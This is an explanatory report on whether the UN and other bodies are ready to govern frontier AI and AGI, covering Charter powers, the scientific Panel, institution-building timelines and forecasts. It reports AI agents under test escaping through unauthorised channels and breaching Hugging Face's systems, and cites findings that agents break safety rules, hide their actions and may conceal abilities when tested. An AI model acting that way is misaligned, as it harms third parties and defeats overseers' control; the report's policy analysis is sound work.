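# The United Nations and the Readiness of Global Governance for Artificial General Intelligence

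## What powers the United Nations has over frontier AI

The United Nations (UN) was founded in 1945 and has 193 member states. It has no treaty on artificial intelligence and no agency with authority over the companies that build it. Governments can, however, use the general powers over peace, security and economic cooperation in the UN's founding treaty, the Charter, to address AI, as they have with many other issues. How much they can do depends on which decisions each UN body is allowed to make. Their reach is also limited because the Charter binds states, while private companies build most frontier AI.

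### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. A model can qualify one year and not the next without changing, so a rule about frontier AI has to specify a test or an amount of computing power to make clear which models it covers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. Since 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" (two words) to mean AI in general, so American statements are easy to misread.

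People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, in good part because they define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves out economic value, treats autonomy as a separate question, and grades systems against skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system at the median counts as "competent" AGI, and one at the 90th percentile as "expert". A system that writes code and answers examination questions better than most professionals, but loses its way when left to run a project for a month, would have a fair claim to be competent AGI on DeepMind's scale but would fail OpenAI's definition because it is not highly autonomous. Two observers could therefore agree on every test result and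 still disagree about whether the system is AGI. A treaty whose duties began "when AGI arrives" would invite that dispute just when those duties might need to take effect. Its drafters would do better to use a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers a duty such as a test or a notification.

### Who can do what at the UN

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it, but it cannot give governments orders. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most other resolutions need a simple majority. If a security question requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council. The Assembly's firmest powers are over the organisation itself, where it approves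 the budget, divides the cost among the members and sets up subsidiary bodies. It created a scientific panel on AI this way in 2025, but it cannot make a government or a company hand over a model for testing.

The power to bind states lies with the fifteen-member Security Council, and Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out how the Council uses it. The Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may call on the parties to accept provisional measures while it considers what to do (Article 40). It may then order steps short of force, such as cutting trade and communications (Article 41), and may use armed force if those are inadequate (Article 42). Every member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25). The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction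 of any state", but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. It also leaves the Council to decide what counts as a threat, so nothing in the text would prevent the Council from treating an AI system as one, as it did an Ebola epidemic in 2014.

The Security Council's voting rules are the obstacle to a binding decision on frontier AI. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes that include the five permanent members, so each of the five has a veto, although by long practice an abstention does not block a decision. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures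 against itself. In *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Reuters describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development. Because both hold a veto, a binding Council decision on frontier AI needs at least the acquiescence of the two governments whose companies it would mostly constrain.

The Security Council can discuss AI more easily than it can act on it, because it treats its agenda as a procedural matter. In September 2026 France, as Council president, convened a meeting on frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

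The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, led by the Secretary-General. It convenes meetings, writes reports and supports the bodies that governments create. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council's attention anything that in his opinion may threaten international peace, but it gives him no further power.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, both work on AI, but each has its own founding treaty, members and governing body. Under its agreements with them, the UN can make recommendations to coordinate their work but cannot command them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model in proposals for an AI inspectorate, also has its own Statute, and its inspectors enter a nuclear plant because the state concerned has signed a safeguards agreement.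 The General Assembly could not create an "IAEA for AI" with comparable rights by vote. Article 59 of the Charter provides for the UN to initiate negotiations among states for a new specialised agency, but the states would then have to sign and ratify the resulting treaty.

### How a UN rule would reach a company

If the Security Council or a new treaty required an outside test before any company released a model above some capability threshold, the duty would fall on states. For an American developer, the US government would have to use an existing law or pass a new one, an American regulator would give the order, and American courts would hear the appeal. If the US government did nothing, other governments would have a complaint under international law against the United States, but not against the company. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears cases only between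 states.

Most UN member states have no direct authority over the companies developing frontier AI. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release that described AI development as "in the hands of a few multinational companies in a few countries". The effects are more widely spread. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, on the day of the Security Council's September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, Australia could bring such a matter to the Security Council or the General Assembly as a situation that might lead to international friction, but it would still be asking other states to act on the company.

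Countries that buy AI have some leverage over developers. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said this must be a condition of sale. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they gain access to markets. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports both proposals. They would bypass the developer's home government, but their force would depend on how much the developer valued the market. A large bloc could perhaps insist on such terms, though Barbados alone probably could not. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, conceded at the same summit that the UN and the other post-war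 institutions are "not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a small number of companies and people.

### What the UN has done so far

Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The seven countries were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was not among them.

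The members made seven recommendations:

1. an independent international scientific panel, to report every year and whenever new risks emerge;
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where states could also share, if they wished, AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies;
3. an exchange to compare AI standards and find the gaps in them;
4. a network of centres to train officials and researchers;
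5. a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and models;
6. a framework for the data on which developers train AI;
7. a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the rest.

None of these would let the UN inspect, license or stop anything. The members deliberately preferred a light network, citing the practical difficulty of building larger institutions. They said that if risks became more acute, AI might require "harder functions", including monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response. Much of the argument in 2026 is over whether the risks have now become that acute.

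Governments took up part of the programme within days. According to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, they adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus at a UN summit on 22 September 2024. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it covers digital policy broadly, from internet access to data. On AI, the states agreed to create a scientific panel and start a global dialogue on governance, the first two items on the Advisory Body's list. The fund was still a proposal by the Secretary-General in November 2026.

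The main steps since then are these:

- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 1 July 2026: the Panel publishes its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: the Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
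- September 2026: Norway and Finland launch a call for control of frontier AI models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, as reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).
- September 2026: the United States and China reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents.
- 23 September 2026: the Security Council holds its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.
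- 23 November 2026: in Bridgetown, Guterres asks states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", in the words that The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reproduces.
- 25 November 2026: an Assembly committee approves a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia drafted the text, and the full Assembly takes it up in December, as stated in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

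### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. One reason is the pace of the technology. According to the Panel's preliminary report, as cited in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. (An agent is software that carries out tasks on its own on a user's behalf.) At the slower rate, the length slightly more than triples in a year. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold, so an agent that can manage an hour's work would manage a full working day's work a year later. The measure reflects the tasks that testers choose, and success on those doesn't guarantee reliability elsewhere. For a diplomat, the difference between the two rates matters less than the fact that both are too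 fast for an annual meeting to keep up with. Use has also spread, with over one billion people now using conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026).

The other reason is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well models find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI says the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not intended for that purpose.

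The intruder entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset that exploited two ways of running code in the company's data-processing pipeline. It then gained higher access rights and moved between internal systems. The intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first blamed a combination of models, including its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. In August it said an internal research model was the main cause.

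Much of this relies on OpenAI's own account. The company's technical report, published on 26 August, showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the breach and that its agents had also reached other third parties' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). However, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July. The review therefore did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

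Interpretations of the breach differ. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity but sees a graver problem in current training methods, which can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The Panel connects the incident with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, but declines to predict whether a severe case will occur. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this turns a company's failure of oversight into a technical mystery and pushes aside corporate liability, a long-established remedy. The Panel's own account of neglected security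 gives this objection considerable support, though a company can be negligent and its agents misaligned at the same time. The emphasis affects who should act. Liability is a matter for national law and courts, in this case chiefly American ones. The Panel suggests that AI safety may also be becoming a matter of collective security, for which the UN Charter gives primary responsibility to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

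## What readiness for AGI means and how long institutions take to build

Readiness is the ability of institutions to perform a needed function to a minimum standard before the AI capability that requires it arrives. For an institution to be ready, the time it still needs to reach that standard (L) must be shorter than the time until the capability arrives (T).

We can estimate L roughly from comparable institutions that governments have built before. T has to come from forecasts, which differ by decades. Forecasters usually give a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A government that plans to finish by that date has only a 50% chance of finishing in time, even if the forecast is sound.

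T also varies by function. The Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents can already break into another company's systems, so T for cross-border incident reporting is zero. Inspectors to check limits on AI training won't be needed until states agree on some limits. A single verdict on whether the world is "ready for AGI" would hide these differences.

### From the risks to the functions

A risk needs international attention when choices made in one country harm people elsewhere and their governments cannot prevent it alone. Economists call such spillovers externalities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI creates them because people can use AI products across borders, and the effects of misuse and accidents can also spread between countries. A state could therefore regulate its own developers well and still be harmed by a model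 built abroad.

Five risks fit this description. The simplest is misuse, such as a criminal in one country using a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. Governments can reduce this risk if someone tests models for dangerous abilities before release and governments warn each other when an attack begins. Managing the risk of losing control of an AI system requires the same tests and warnings, and someone with the authority to order the system stopped.

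States race because each government fears losing its lead if it is cautious, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. A promise of restraint does little unless rivals make the same promise and each side can check that the others are keeping it, so this risk calls for negotiation and verification. Concentration of power gives a few companies and their home governments leverage over everyone else, so other states need their own source of evidence and a say in decisions. Unequal benefits are mostly a matter of money, computing power and skills, and rules would do little to reduce the inequality.

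Seven functions follow from these risks.

| Function | Risks that call for it | Minimum capacity that would count as ready |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | All five | Independent experts can see developers' unpublished results and report to every government within weeks of a major change |
| Negotiating | Racing, concentration of power | A forum that includes the United States and China has a mandate to agree on a text, and one objector cannot stop the rest from going ahead |
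| Testing models | Misuse, loss of control | A competent public body tests every frontier model before release or wide internal use, and other governments can rely on the results |
| Handling incidents | Misuse, loss of control | Every state that hosts a frontier developer has a contact point on duty at all hours and warns affected states within a day |
| Verifying agreements | Racing | Each party can detect a large breach in time to respond, without learning its rivals' secrets |
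| Taking binding decisions | Loss of control, racing, concentration of power | Someone with authority can order a halt within days, and national law lets the home government impose it on the company |
| Paying for the work and building capacity | Unequal benefits, concentration of power | Funding is secure for several years, the bodies can hire people who understand frontier models, and poorer states have officials who can use the results |

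These are low standards, and a cautious government might well want more. They concern what an institution can do, whatever its legal form. A committee with a mandate but no staff would fail to meet them, as would an emergency contact list that nobody had tried. An informal arrangement between two AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could meet them.

### Two maps of possible institutions

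Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, began with a slightly different list of eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped the eight functions into four model institutions.

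1. A **Commission on Frontier AI** would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would have far less research to draw on, since a recent IPCC assessment used 14,000 scientific papers, and governments might try to bend its findings.
2. An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help states to adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. International standard-setting is slow, and states would need a reason to join.
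3. A **Frontier AI Collaborative**, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. It could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.
4. An **AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that safety research needs. It could also draw safety specialists away from the companies where the most advanced systems are.

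The Panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 resembles the first of these, and the UN has nothing like the other three. Ho and colleagues thought a commission would be worth having in most circumstances, but warned that broad political representation could make scientific consensus harder to reach.

In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Their categories overlap heavily with those of Ho and colleagues.

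| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Common precedent | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | Almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, and AI has had nothing similar |
| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20, meetings of treaty parties | None | A wide membership may agree only on the lowest common denominator, and a narrow one may split the world |
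| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may lag behind the models |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | The same organisation, if it monitored compliance | States might never accept such intrusive oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | Countermeasures may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
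| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | Models could leak |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | Dangerous technology could spread |

Emergency response is the more significant of the two gaps. Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals for it in 2023, when most writers were focused on preventing harm or copying the IAEA. Three years later, it is the function governments need soonest, but the academic literature contains fewer designs for it than for an inspectorate.

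### How much needs international rules, and from how many bodies

Much of AI policy needs no international rule. If a hiring system discriminates against applicants in Lyon, a French court can deal with it. Ho and colleagues leave privacy and bias to domestic rules, and propose that an international regulator focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. Billions of people use AI every day, so an agency responsible for all of it could hardly work efficiently.

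Maas and Villalobos also describe several alternatives to new institutions for problems that cross borders. A state that controls a large market or a scarce input can regulate alone and rely on the effects abroad, as the United States has done with export controls on AI chips. Lawyers can apply existing law on human rights, armed conflict and state responsibility, much of which applies to any technology. Governments can also extend the work of existing bodies, such as the ITU. These options avoid the years it takes to found an organisation, but they do less to reduce racing between states, because a state cannot use its own law to reassure rivals that it will restrain itself.

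A narrow agenda also has a political drawback. Restrictions on frontier AI matter most to the countries that build it, while many others care more about access. If negotiators drop access to save time, those governments lose their main reason to take part. Ho and colleagues suggest offering safe AI technology or computing power to states that join. Maas and Villalobos cite a similar idea from Stafford and Trager, who compare it with the nuclear bargain in which states without weapons receive help with civilian technology. It would make sense to keep the restrictions narrow and the incentives generous. The parties would still have to revise what the restrictions cover often, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

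States could give all these tasks to one central body or spread them over many. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with no hierarchy among them, a "regime complex". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to become a regime complex and sees managing the resulting fragmentation as the essential task. Governments have long disagreed over how to regulate the internet, including how far the state should control it, and Carnegie cites contentious elections for the leadership of the ITU as one result. It expects similar disagreements over AI to carry over into global bodies.

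Several bodies can start sooner than one, because some already exist and the others need only a few willing members. A deadlock in one need not stop the rest. Ho and colleagues note that small groups of states with the relevant expertise may have to handle urgent risks at first, and that wide membership matters more for long-term consensus. They add that these groups may find it harder to enlist other countries later. A regime complex made up of many bodies also leaves gaps that nobody is responsible for, and it can leave countries out. The UN's advisory body examined seven initiatives in 2024, and 118 countries belonged to none of them.

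Several institutions can perform some functions, but others need a single one. Several scientific assessments can check one another, and several testing institutes can share the work. Emergency warnings need one network that everyone knows to call. An order to halt a system also has to come from a single recognised authority, because a developer that received conflicting orders from two bodies could choose which to follow.

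### The Council of Presidents' report

A report making the case for central institutions, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, reached the General Assembly in May 2025. An expert panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly wrote it (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). The council consists of former Assembly presidents and has no power to act for the UN. David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025) in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, likens the council to Britain's House of Lords and warmly recommends the report. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member of the expert panel. Bengio is also one of Ho's co-authors and now co-chairs the UN's scientific Panel.

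The experts asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four steps there:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warning;
- an international system of best practices and certification for AGI that is secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention on AGI;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible.

Three months later the Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which cover AI much more broadly. The Panel does part of what the observatory would do, but the Assembly set up no body to certify models.

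Press coverage made the report seem more official than it was. NDTV attributed the warning to the United Nations itself in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. The main objections to an agency of this kind predate the report, and Maas and Villalobos collect several. Drexel and Depp doubt that states could ever negotiate oversight as intense as the IAEA's. Howard fears that central control over frontier AI would entrench the companies that already lead. Drexel and Depp's objection doesn't rule out a request as modest as a feasibility study, since feasibility is what they question. Howard's objection would remain even if the study found that an agency could work.

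Defining AGI is a further difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), slides prepared for the Council a year later, divides AGI into three stages. The earliest covers systems that can equal or surpass human intelligence in "diverse cognitive tasks", a phrase too loose to trigger a treaty's duties.

### How long institutions have taken

An agency or convention would also take time to build. The table shows how long seven international processes took or have taken so far. Each has several possible starting points, and the choice of starting point can change the measured duration by years.

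| Process | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, 8 December 1953 | Statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Convention on notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | In force, 27 October 1986 | 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances | Vienna framework convention adopted, 22 March 1985 | In force, 1 January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
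| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group set up in Geneva, March 1980 | In force, 29 April 1997 | 17 years |
| Comprehensive nuclear test-ban treaty | Negotiations begin, January 1994 | Adopted September 1996, not in force | Almost 33 years so far |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | First expert meeting, May 2014 | Text due by 2028 | About 14 years, if states meet the deadline |
| UN scientific Panel on AI | Recommendation, September 2024 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | 1 year 9 months |

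An institution can legally exist for years before it can do its job. Maas and Villalobos, citing Sepasspour and Law, report that the IAEA was founded in 1957 but adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997. On that timeline, an "IAEA for AI" could exist on paper within four years and still need decades to acquire the powers its supporters want.

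Governments concluded the notification convention quickly because most of the preparation was already done. Fallout from Chernobyl had crossed much of Europe, so they did not need to debate whether the danger was real. The IAEA already had members, staff and a place to meet, and the guidelines it had published the year before on reporting cross-border releases gave the drafters a starting text. The new duty was narrow and easy to meet, since a state only had to tell others about an accident. The convention required consent from only three states and took effect thirty days after the third consented.

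The ozone negotiators had some of the same advantages. They had a framework convention to build on, and scientists had announced the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest came to support controls as substitutes became likely. The Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. But it took more than fourteen years to enter into force if the count starts in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about the ozone layer.

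The slower processes either placed greater demands on states or let a few states block the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention required governments to destroy their entire chemical weapons stockpiles and admit inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

The autonomous-weapons talks run by consensus under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, so any one of them can stop an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Seven countries proposed this year to start negotiating binding rules. On 21 November they instead got a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month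 earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, but under the consensus rule their large majority did little to speed up the process.

Some of the conditions that helped in 1986 also exist for frontier AI. The Hugging Face breach was a visible shock, and a handful of companies in two countries do most of the relevant work. Within about two months, the United States and China had a narrow agreement on incidents. But in July there was no AI body comparable to the IAEA, which in 1986 already had a staff, a membership and a draft text.

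### When the capability might arrive

The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a more demanding standard than AGI, before 2028.

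Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face breach. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November 2026 below 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, most of which reached the level of a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

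Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that progress is much slower. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures. The two sides therefore looked largely at different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied.

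The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts often. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. A forecast that moves by years within twelve months is a poor basis for a treaty deadline, but it is still a reasonable warning that the deadline could be close.

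Broader surveys give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median AI expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on geopolitical questions, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI is strict, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, as Lee (2026) describes it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The institute questioned its panel in April and May, before the summer's breaches and METR's study.

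AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. This change in wording moved the date by 56 years, far more than any recent evidence has. The survey dates from December 2024 and probably under-represented researchers at frontier companies.

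Recent forecasting errors suggest treating the later dates with some suspicion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Still, a forecaster who is wrong about next year's test scores can be right that the last tenth of human work will take decades to automate.

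On the fast forecast, T is at most thirteen months from late November 2026. Of the completed processes in the table, only the notification convention took less time. A new process as fast as the Panel's would produce its first report in August 2028, and one as fast as the IAEA's founding would bring a statute into force in mid-2030. The researchers' date of 2042 would leave time for another IAEA but not quite for another Chemical Weapons Convention, which would take until late 2043. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 would leave time for either.

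Governments can start preparing without deciding which forecast is right. There is little reason to delay incident contacts and shared testing, which are quick to set up and would be useful even if AGI were decades away. A treaty with inspections takes much longer, and negotiators who wait for the forecast of early AGI to prove correct will start too late. If they start now, however, they might write detailed limits for a kind of AI that developers soon abandon. Letting the treaty's parties adjust the technical limits later would reduce that risk, and the Montreal Protocol allows such adjustments for ozone-depleting chemicals.

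T is also partly a matter of choice. The forecast for 2027 assumes nobody slows down, and Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would give institutions more time, but a lasting one would depend on negotiation and verification, two of the functions that take longest to build.

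## How scientific evidence reaches governments

Governments can hardly negotiate limits on frontier AI without an agreed account of what it can do. The UN's scientific Panel on AI exists to write that account for all member states. At a minimum, its experts need to be able to see developers' unpublished results and report within weeks of a major change. So far, the Panel has done much better at reporting quickly than at getting access to those results.

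### The Panel's mandate and members

Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Panel analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give governments a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year, and can add briefs on single issues whenever it sees a need. It can therefore report that safeguards are failing, but not tell governments which law to pass. It doesn't test models itself, and no company has to give it data.

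The Assembly also confined the Panel to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse out of its preliminary report. Military and non-military uses are hard to separate for frontier models. The Panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel can warn governments that criminals might use this ability, but it cannot assess how an army would use it, even though military rivalry is a strong motive for states to race to develop AI.

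The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from more than 2,600 after an open call. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and 34 other countries have one each. Members, who help write the body's reports, serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

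The Panel's members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award for computing, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the Panel for the content. According to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

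The Panel first met in March 2026. It gathered in Madrid for three days in April, held more than 60 meetings online, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member had to endorse every point. Requiring broad consensus makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist, but it can also exclude early signs of trouble that only a few specialists have noticed, so the Panel's warnings are more likely to be too weak than too strong.

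### What the Panel found in July

The Panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

When every leading model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer show which one is better. Models may also have memorised the answers during training, so published scores on ordinary tests may be too high. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and could then hide what they are able to do, so scores on tests for dangerous abilities may be too low.

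The inputs to AI are highly concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all these models. The computing figures leave out secret clusters, but there would have to be a great many of those to change the overall picture. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nine-tenths of the computing power in the known clusters, and an agreement that included neither could cover only the remaining tenth.

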